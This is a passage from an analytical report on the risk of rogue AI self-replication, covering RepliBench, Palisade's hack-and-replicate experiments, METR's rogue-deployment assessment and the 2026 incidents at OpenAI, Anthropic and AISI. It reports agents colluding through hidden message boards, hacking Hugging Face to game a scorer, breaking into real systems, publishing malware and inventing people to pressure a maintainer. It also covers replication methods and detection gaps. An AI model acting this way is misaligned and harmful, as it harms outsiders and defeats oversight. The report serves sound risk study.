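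That 60% seems to be the only published number for anything close to this step. It is conditional on attempts to remove the agents failing, which is a demanding condition. Multiplying it by the probability that today's kind of agent survives would mix two different populations. The estimate also goes only as far as loss of control, and there seems to be no published probability that a surviving population would go on to cause extinction.

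Ngo considered the argument from natural selection fairly weak, because evolution is much slower than deliberate design. Segerie accepted this, but expected open-source programmers to keep improving the agents and making them cheaper to run. Selection also doesn't clearly favour agents that cause a catastrophe. Agents that stay quiet and harmless are less likely to provoke a serious effort to remove them, so they may survive better than agents that fight humanity.

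Ngo's main objection adds a step to the chain. To remain dangerous, rogue agents would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies do, with far less computing power, while people hunted them. If they fell behind, defenders would have much stronger AI. He thought a superintelligent AI could do this, but for systems near human level he worried more about the millions of copies that people would deploy on purpose, including on sensitive work. He compared the fear of rogue agents to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China were racing to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons.

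There may be ways around that step. One commenter suggested that agents with good hacking skills could steal the companies' progress. Greenblatt answered that the companies might stop. If AI turned out to be dangerous, governments might want to slow its development, which would give rogue agents time to catch up. He guessed that if quite powerful AIs were at large, a serious attempt to slow development might be 20% less likely to work. Ngo thought that any world able to pause AI development could easily restrain rogue agents too. Greenblatt agreed that this was likely, perhaps 60%, but didn't find that reassuring enough.

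Greenblatt also pointed out that rogue agents are more likely to exist if AI systems are badly misaligned, which is also when people would most need to slow down. In his argument, rogue agents can make it harder to prevent a catastrophe that starts inside a company, even if they don't cause one themselves. A chain that ends with rogue agents attacking people leaves out this indirect harm.

Other commenters expected serious damage short of extinction. One thought that rogue agents could take over people only if robots were also everywhere, but that they might wreck banking, cryptography and trust in anything connected to the internet, with effects like those of a major solar flare. Whether such damage is catastrophic depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) counted hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage as catastrophic, and a worldwide wave of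 ransomware could plausibly cause that much without threatening human survival.

To cause extinction, the agents would therefore have to not only persist but also gain some decisive ability, such as making a biological weapon, before anyone stops them. For them to remain a costly nuisance, defenders would have to stay ahead for as long as the agents survive, which could be a long time. Both sides of the debate made plausible arguments but offered almost no evidence about how far behind a hunted population of agents would fall, so forecasters have little basis for putting this step near 0% or near 100%.

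### Replication in company safety policies

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the ability to replicate was enough on its own to put a model at Critical, the highest of four risk levels for autonomy. A model reached that level if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, or if it could copy itself out past existing security. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. If safeguards couldn't bring a model below Critical, the company would not develop it further.

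OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved autonomous replication and adaptation from the risks OpenAI tracks to a list of "Research Categories", for which it was still working out the threats and the tests. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said in its announcement that the research categories didn't yet meet these criteria, but not which criteria replication failed. The last criterion is close to what Ngo and Segerie were arguing about, since it is hard to call a population of AIs remediable if nobody can remove it.

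Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI now worried about replication only when someone could identify a particular harm that would follow. He thought it was hopeless to defend only against moves one can describe in detail. His objection applies the complaint about missing alternative routes to a company's rules, because if OpenAI waits for a complete chain from replication to disaster, it will ignore every chain that nobody has thought of.

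There is also a reasonable case for the change. Ngo said METR had introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure. Ngo also said that Paul Christiano, another of Kinniment's co-authors, regretted how often people treated it as a threat in its own right. Useful agents need many of the same skills anyway, such as renting a server and installing software. If companies can test directly for dangerous hacking or for the ability to automate AI research, replication matters less as a warning sign. It would still matter as a threat if Wijk is right that escaped agents would be hard to remove.

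Anthropic made a similar change earlier. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required a higher level of safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could do various things leading up to autonomous replication. The October 2024 version replaced this requirement with a "checkpoint". According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of advanced software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic described this as a stage on the way to managing systems that might automate AI research, or earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in large operations that are hard to shut down.

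Anthropic's announcement of its updated Responsible Scaling Policy listed two abilities that would require stronger safeguards, including doing AI research independently. Replication was no longer on the list, and one critic complained that Anthropic hadn't explained why.

Both companies have kept revising their policies. Anthropic (2026) published a third version of its policy in February. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

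## RepliBench and Palisade: testing single steps and testing the whole chain

While OpenAI and Anthropic were reducing the role of replication in their safety policies, other researchers were building better tests of it. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a large set of tests for the separate steps of replication. A year later Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had agents attempt an unbroken chain of steps, from breaking into a computer to running a copy of a model on it.

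Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues chose the tests in *RepliBench* with a modified fault tree, like those in Rasmussen's reactor study. They started from successful replication and traced it back to four groups of abilities, which they call domains. They split these into 20 task families, with 86 tasks in all, and tested five models on them. The agents worked in a closed environment, mostly with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers.

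| Domain | Example task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy weights to another server past security of varying strength | Beat simple security, struggled with more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud company | Handled websites and cryptocurrency well, failed every identity check |
| Replicating onto new machines | Set up copies that can set up further copies | Struggled |
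| Persisting on those machines | Build a system for controlling many machines at once | Struggled to set up agents that would keep running |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, and on 9 when counting only the hardest versions of the tasks. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

In the identity check, an agent had to produce a selfie and a matching identity document. Some models drew a crude card out of simple shapes. In *RepliBench*, a summary of the work, AISI said it expected later models to do much better because image generators had improved since the test. Bengio and colleagues still counted identity checks among the remaining obstacles in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

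Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves. They thought the ability could soon emerge if models improved in the areas where they still fell short, or if people helped them. For example, one person willing to use their passport could get an agent past the identity check.

Scores have since risen quickly. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete several harder actions in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI also wrote, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, that a perfect score would not show that a model would try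 to replicate.

### Turning four scores into one probability

AISI also published the top score in each domain for the third quarter of 2025. These were 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for replicating onto new machines and 70% for persisting there. If we treat them as the chances of getting through four required steps, the chance of completing all four lies between zero and 46%, the lowest of the scores. If the steps are independent, it is

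0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 = 22%

This 22% isn't a forecast of real-world replication, or a good estimate of how often one of these models would have completed the four simplified steps in a row. One reason is that the top scores may belong to different models. If one model is best at obtaining weights and another at persisting, neither has all four top scores, and the product for each is lower than 22%.

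A domain score also isn't the probability of getting through a step. An average of 84% could mean that a model has an 84% chance on every task, or that it always passes most tasks and never passes the rest. In the second case, success depends on whether the chain requires a task the model can't do. A model that fails every identity check can't complete a chain that includes one, whatever its average. But some companies rent out servers without checking identity, and an agent that breaks into a server doesn't have to rent one. AISI's tests can rule out replication only if its fault tree includes all the practical routes.

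Another complication is that the original paper's figures allow ten tries. If the tries are independent, a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries means a 6.7% chance on each try. Multiplying the chances for four steps gives 6.25% at 50% per step, but about 1 in 50,000 at 6.7% per step.

Which figure is closer to the truth depends on what happens after a failure. An agent that makes a mistake while signing up for a cloud account can probably start again, so allowing ten tries is reasonable. An agent that sets off an alarm while copying its weights may not get a second try. And if a model makes the same mistake every time, the tries aren't independent and more of them won't help.

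Failures on different tasks may also share a cause. Black and colleagues' agents sometimes claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing. Some refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and some skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical. Suppose a model refuses to cooperate in 20% of runs and succeeds in the rest. If four steps are tested separately, it scores 80% on each, and multiplying the scores gives 41%. But if the model decides whether to cooperate only once, at the start of a continuous run, it completes the whole chain 80% of the time.

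The product of the steps' probabilities can also be too high. An agent tested on a single step starts with a clean machine and an empty context window, whereas an agent partway through a long chain has to deal with its earlier mistakes and has already filled part of that window. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that small models can do many of the steps individually but make mistakes when they combine them. Researchers have to run the whole chain to find out whether the product is too high or too low overall.

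### Palisade's whole-chain experiment

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could copy themselves in 2024, and again with more models in 2025. In the later study, 11 of 32 AI systems created a separate, working copy of themselves without step-by-step instructions. One fairly small model succeeded in 70% of its attempts. But the agents already had access to the place where the copy would run, so they didn't have to break into anything.

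*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) added a test of the break-in. Each of Palisade's basic runs used two simulated machines on an isolated network. One held the agent's files and a set of weights, and the other ran a website with one deliberate weakness. The agent had to find the weakness itself, take control of the second machine, transfer the weights and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

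The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they copied a Qwen model's weights instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well they can install another model on a machine they have broken into, not how well they could steal and install their own weights.

| Model | Runs refused | Runs attempted | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
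|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 | 47 | 45 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 | 85 | 77 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 | 36 | 34 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
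| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

Going by release dates, Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months, and OpenAI's went from 0% to 33% in seven. The samples are small, but chance can't explain differences this large. With 36 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. That makes sense for measuring ability, especially since people can retrain a public model to stop refusing. Including the refusals shows how often these particular requests produced a copy, and lowers the success rate from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and from 81% to 73% for Opus 4.6.

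### Where the runs failed

Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It found the weights in 35 of them, transferred the weights in 8, started the software that runs the model in 4, and ended up with a working copy in 2. The success rates for the five stages were therefore 100%, 97%, 23%, 50% and 50%. Because each rate is conditional on success at the previous stage, their product is the overall success rate, 2 in 36. This is a conversion funnel of the kind Kaufman described when he defended chain estimates, with rates calculated from counted attempts.

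Those five rates average 64%, but Opus 4 replicated only 6% of the time. For Opus 4.6 the average is 96%. An average score like AISI's 60% is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would complete a chain. The average can rise steadily while the end-to-end success rate stays near zero and then rises sharply.

The rise from 6% to 81% reflects later Claude models getting better at moving and running a large model, not at hacking. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Palisade links the improvement to progress in both hacking and coding. But Opus 4 already broke into this easy target every time, which left no room to improve at that stage. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but only 6 of the 26 models it started gave a proper answer. Opus 4.6 succeeded at each stage at least 85% of the time.

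Success in the first half of the chain poorly predicted the final result. GPT-5 took control of the target in 96% of its attempts but never produced a working copy, whereas Qwen3.6-27B took control in only 58% and produced a copy in 33%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Qwen agents handed the second half of the task to a new agent with an empty context window, while Claude and GPT did everything in one session. Palisade made this change for Qwen because a single agent could run out of context.

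Some runs also failed at the handover to a second agent. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs but started a second agent in only 15 of them. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the second agent running out of room or a slow transfer timing out. Testing each step separately with a fresh agent would have missed the handover.

### Copies that make copies

Palisade also tested whether copies could make more copies, as a spreading population would require. The researchers saved a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then had that copy attack a new target with a different weakness. It succeeded in 9% of attempts, and a copy of that copy succeeded in 6%, again leaving out refusals. The first-generation rate was 19%. Each new generation started from a successful copy, so the three rates can be multiplied. The chance of three generations in a row is about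 1 in 1,000 with one attempt at each, though it would be higher for an agent that could keep trying.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented server in Canada. It copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help, before the researchers stopped it. If each jump had the 33% success rate measured in the laboratory and the jumps were independent, only 1 run in 27 would get that far. The demonstration proves that such a run is possible, but a single run can't establish how often one would succeed.

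### What Palisade supplied

All these success rates are conditional on things that Palisade arranged in advance. A rogue agent would have to manage without them:

- The researchers told the agent to replicate. A rogue agent would have to decide to do it or receive the instruction from someone else.
- The weights were already on the agent's machine. A model like Claude would first have to steal its own.
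- The agent knew the address of its target.
- The target had one easy weakness, and breaking in led straight to login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely expose.
- The target had enough memory, disk space and powerful chips to run the model.
- Nobody was watching the network or trying to stop the intruder.

Using 81% as the probability of replication in a chain estimate would mean treating every item on this list as certain. Air and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of them. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable from the internet and are insecure enough for today's public models to break into.

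Even if such servers are rare, an agent that can search widely could find enough for its first few copies. If one machine in 100,000 were suitable, an agent that checked a million could expect to find ten. Further growth would depend on how many suitable machines remained and whether the owners noticed the search. The hardware for a small model is also becoming less of an obstacle. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, close to the $1 an hour that Segerie assumed when he asked whether rogue agents could earn enough to cover their costs.

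It is harder to estimate whether an agent would try to replicate without being told to. By December 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested did so when they controlled a group of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. The probability depends heavily on the situation, so a forecaster can't take a single figure from either result. If a criminal deliberately releases an agent, it is realistic to assume that the agent has been told to replicate.

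### Soft targets and the reply to critics

Security experts mostly accepted the results but doubted they would carry over to real networks. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, said the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He thought this was probably the first time a model had used a security flaw to copy itself onto a new server, and he saw value in the research. But he expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring, because sending 100 gigabytes through the network after every break-in would be very noticeable.

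Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, he said that the most powerful models currently need too much hardware to spread this way, and that criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks are a more realistic worry. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, called Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer), but he thought the speed of improvement was new.

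Palisade concedes that strong defences would stop most attempts today but doesn't expect that to last, because AI hacking skills are improving quickly. Air and colleagues also doubt that defenders would react in time. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. They add that large transfers are routine on machines that run AI models.

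That last point weakens O'Reilly's objection, because the obstacles aren't independent. A 100-gigabyte transfer would stand out in an ordinary office, but an ordinary office has few machines that could run the model. If an agent has found suitable hardware, it is probably somewhere that people move files this large every day. Multiplying separate estimates for finding hardware and going unnoticed would therefore underestimate the chance of doing both. But people who own expensive chips have a good reason to check what is running on them. The 10-day figure is also for typical intrusions, and thousands of related ones would probably attract attention much sooner.

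A strong criticism of Palisade's experiment is that its targets were artificial, though later work partly addresses this. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI worm that spread through a test network of varied devices by exploiting weaknesses common in real companies.

Palisade also built a public simulator to show how fast agents could spread if they never ran out of targets. According to The Decoder, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve simulated hours, which the researchers call an upper limit. Simple compounding gives roughly the same number. If every copy makes one attempt each 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, the population grows 1.81-fold each round, and one agent becomes about 13,000 after sixteen rounds.

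But this growth requires every copy to be as capable as Opus, and the copies Opus made in the experiment were Qwen models. At the same pace, but with Qwen3.5-122B's own first-generation rate of 19%, one agent would become fewer than 20 in twelve hours. To approach 13,000, somebody would first have to get the weights of a model like Opus outside its developer's control, and the copies would then need enough machines that can run it.

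## METR's 2026 risk assessment and the incidents of that summer

Palisade's agents copied themselves because researchers had told them to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study METR published in May of what agents might do without being told. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR judged it plausible that the companies' own agents were able to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work by themselves and no person knows about it, and that they had a motive to do so. It thought such a small deployment would probably not survive an active investigation.

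A rogue deployment falls short of rogue replication because the agents run on the company's own computers and the company can switch them off once it finds them. METR was studying the first of the five steps in the chain and an early stage of the second.

METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic for this work, imagining that he was an evil Claude and trying to work out how to start such a deployment without getting caught. The exercise supplied the motive, as Palisade's instructions did, so it could provide evidence only about means and opportunity.

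A rogue deployment needs all three, so this is a chain, but METR judged it in words and didn't multiply probabilities. That avoids inventing precise figures but leaves the overall probability unclear. If the three conditions are independent and "plausible" means a 50% chance of each, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If it means 80%, the chance is 51%. People can also drop the word when they repeat the conclusion. Wiblin, who works at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the much stronger claim that AI models "now have the means, the motive, and the opportunity" at all four companies.

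### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The test did not give them direct internet access, according to OpenAI (2026).

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages in a service that supplied software to their test environments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators, Wijk and Greenblatt,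 had taken part in the 2024 debate about whether the world could remove escaped agents.

They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how their test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead they spent days trying to learn how the scoring worked.

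A forecaster who had listed "the agent wants to survive" as a required step would have missed this, because some agents did nearly the opposite of trying to survive. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs because the results would help the other agents. "Recruiter" agents looked for volunteers that had little of their computing budget left.

But the same motive makes the later steps of the chain less likely, because an agent that breaks out to pass a test has little reason to stay out afterwards. One agent, which had coordinated hundreds of others, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after finding no connection to the programs it was trying to exploit. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the break-in rate of agents like these by the survival rate of agents that try to survive.

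The evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. These were far too long for people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was describing, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also lists less common reasons for joining the attack, including obtaining shared infrastructure and login details. Some agents therefore sought resources, but as a way of passing the test.

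### How far they got along the chain

The agents had part of the required capability. They found previously unknown weaknesses, and in under 13 hours they went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator access across several groups of machines. But OpenAI's technical report on the incident doesn't describe any agent installing a working copy of itself, which is the ability Palisade tested.

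The models also did not get outside OpenAI's control in the sense that rogue replication requires, because they kept running on OpenAI's computers. Their commands and files did reach other companies' computers, and they took login details, some internal data and four private collections of code from Hugging Face.

They acquired resources without earning or spending money. They used a cloud machine someone else was renting, and stored files in a stranger's account whose login details had leaked. These resources were enough for an attack, but running a large model would have taken much more.

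The evidence on survival is mixed. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had administrator rights over the software service. By the next day it had replaced the service with a clean copy, wiping an earlier message board, but new agents had built another by 8 July. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first broke in. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity again until 19 July, eleven days after the agents first reached the internet. That is close to the 10-day median that Palisade's researchers cited for detecting an intruder.

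Also on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI began shutting the activity down the next day. By 23 July it had stopped all work with the model family mainly responsible, except for one version that it didn't find until 29 July. The agents' notes and files outlasted the agents that wrote them, much as in replication by copying text files, but OpenAI had launched each new agent itself.

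### One service and 198 unsolved tasks

The attack also shows how far a conditional probability can differ from an unconditional one. At least 10,000 agents ran, so the 700 attackers were at most 7% of them, but they were 58% of the agents that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A forecaster who gave every agent a 7% chance of attacking, and treated the agents as independent, would have thought it practically impossible for 90% of those 533 to attack.

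Before they met, most of these agents already had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the 898. They made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

The software service was another shared cause, because it gave the agents a way to reach the internet, a place to meet and somewhere to leave files. If a forecaster in June had given each of these a 10% chance, multiplying them would have given 0.1%. But if one weak service was enough for all three, the right estimate for all three together was close to 10%.

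OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. These factors were connected, though the phrase suggests a coincidence. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to search for help, and persistence gave them time to find the message board. OpenAI also found that its training had reinforced improvised communication between agents. Agents had built message boards in May and June too, so messages between agents were not rare.

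The incident fits METR's May conclusion fairly well. Hundreds of agents pursued their own project for days without OpenAI's knowledge, and the project ended soon after OpenAI understood what was happening. But an active investigation ends a rogue deployment only if the investigators recognise what they have found. On 27 June, an alert had already led OpenAI's staff to an earlier message board, and they advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

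### Anthropic's tests with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. Claude's task was to find secret information on a fictional company's network. Claude was told that there was no internet access, but the internet had been left connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped to run the tests.

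Claude therefore had nothing to escape from, and it did not deliberately try to get out of its environment or copy out its own weights in any of the six runs. A chain that required an agent to break out first would have put the risk of such an incident near zero.

OpenAI's agents had to break out to reach the internet, Claude had access by mistake, and agents at AISI were given it deliberately. A forecaster who considered only a breakout would have missed the other two ways agents got access.

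Four of the six runs came from one test, in which the fictional company happened to have the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another test, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped after concluding that it was real.

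In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers share code. It needed an email address to open an account there, and to get one it first tried to obtain a phone number. It tried several ways to get money to pay for the number, but all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it. A forecaster who treated getting money as a required step would have expected the attempt to end when those efforts failed.

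Anthropic's incidents provide little evidence about whether agents could survive removal, since no agent tried to keep running, but they provide some about detection. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but 15 real machines had already run it.

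Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It found no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own, and thinks Claude arguably had good reason to believe it was in a simulation. This explanation fits well for the model that stopped when it learned it was not in a simulation, but less well for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 carried on in four runs, and reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise in only two of them.

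### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

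AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that several attempts had nearly succeeded and had failed because people were vigilant.

The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none. The runs also weren't independent. One agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the actions, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions that agent left behind.

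AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, which was about 1 in 23,500. AISI gave every agent open internet access and counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only intrusions that succeeded. The gap therefore doesn't show that the agents AISI tested were 2,000 times as dangerous, and Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of tests. A forecaster estimating the probability that an agent will attack outsiders could get almost any number from these two reports, depending on what they chose to count.

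Impossible tasks partly explain the misbehavior here too. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise appear solvable only by going beyond the permitted methods. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so fixing broken tests would not remove all the risk.

### The same five steps in each case

| Step | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's tests | AISI's runs |
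|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Advanced hacking, but no working copies | Basic hacking, but no working copies | Deception and attempted hacking, but no working copies |
| Getting outside control | No; agents broke through to the internet, but the models stayed on OpenAI's machines | No; the internet was on by mistake | No; the internet was on by choice |
| Acquiring resources | Other people's machines and accounts | Stolen login details and a free email account, but no money | Online accounts under false names |
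| Surviving removal | Agents regained access once, then OpenAI shut them down | Not tested | No, although later agents reused what earlier ones had left |
| Causing catastrophe | No | No | No |

In all three cases, agents acted against outsiders while still running on machines that their developers or testers could switch off. The five-step chain covers only catastrophes caused by *escaped* agents, so even a perfect estimate of it would leave out the harm that agents can do without escaping. Ngo had argued in 2024 that the agents people deploy on purpose were the bigger worry, and these incidents support his view. But none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they don't establish how much risk the chain leaves out.

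The three cases should count for much less than three independent successes, because all of them involved hacking tests of very capable models with some safeguards switched off, and Mythos 5 appears in two of them. In the earlier example, three independent successes would raise the probability of the permissive world, where each step succeeds 90% of the time instead of 10%, from 25% to 99.6%. The three cases are also evidence about parts of steps, since none completed the second step.

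### Safeguards off, and agents stopped

Customers don't use the models under these conditions, which is the best argument against reading too much into that summer's incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models had reduced safeguards. OpenAI later ran preliminary experiments with the software and instructions from its products, and found that models became over a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. AISI had seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

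These are good reasons not to apply the test rates to ordinary use. But even if the rate of incidents per agent were a hundred times lower, there could still be many incidents if customers ran a hundred times as many agents. The companies' safeguards also don't help if someone steals the weights. And companies test their newest models without full safeguards to find out what those models can do, so the conditions of that summer will recur unless the companies change how they test.

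Every agent also stopped, and none is known to have kept a copy of itself running, but this is weaker evidence about survival than it seems. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face locked the rest out. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs. Hugging Face therefore faced a group that had already lost most of its leaders and had not tried to set up copies elsewhere. Removing agents that were hiding on many companies' machines would be much harder.

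The incidents justify higher estimates for some of the early steps, especially for agents hacking outsiders without being told to. They are much weaker evidence of whether agents could run copies of themselves, pay for them and keep them hidden, and there were still no known cases of rogue replication. Knowing why agents misbehave would help in deciding how far to revise the estimates for the later steps. In late July, METR urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

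It is unclear whether newer models will behave better. Anthropic noted that only the most recent of its three models stopped when it realised its target was real, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. But in September, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's previous models had.

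## Anthropic's October 2026 replication study and the charge of exaggeration

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet". According to the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Anthropic expanded on that warning in a study it published on 12 October. Zhou and Freeman, the Anthropic researchers who wrote it, thought small AI models might be able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes within months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study interesting but saw "vendor exaggeration" in it.

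Zhou and Freeman's four steps of spreading are finding a target, gaining the ability to run programs on it, getting a model working there, and continuing from the new machine. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* counts five, because it treats moving the files as a separate step. Neither list includes surviving attempts at removal or doing enormous damage, which are two later steps in the longer chain to catastrophe.

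### Three experiments with four models

| Experiment | Model | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Worked on 8 of 9 types of hardware | The types included Macs and data-centre chips |
| Running a model on cheap devices | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.39 tokens per second | 15 TV boxes on a local network |
| Spreading across a network | GLM-5.2, which installed Llama 3.1 8B | All eight machines in four of five trials, seven in the fifth | Simulated devices with no password; GLM-5.2 ran elsewhere |

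Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the fullest independent account of the conditions. In the set-up experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights file) had to get a model running on different kinds of machine, from small Nvidia boards to a gaming PC and specialised AI chips from Google and AMD. The experiment therefore mostly tested hardware other than smart ovens and TV boxes.

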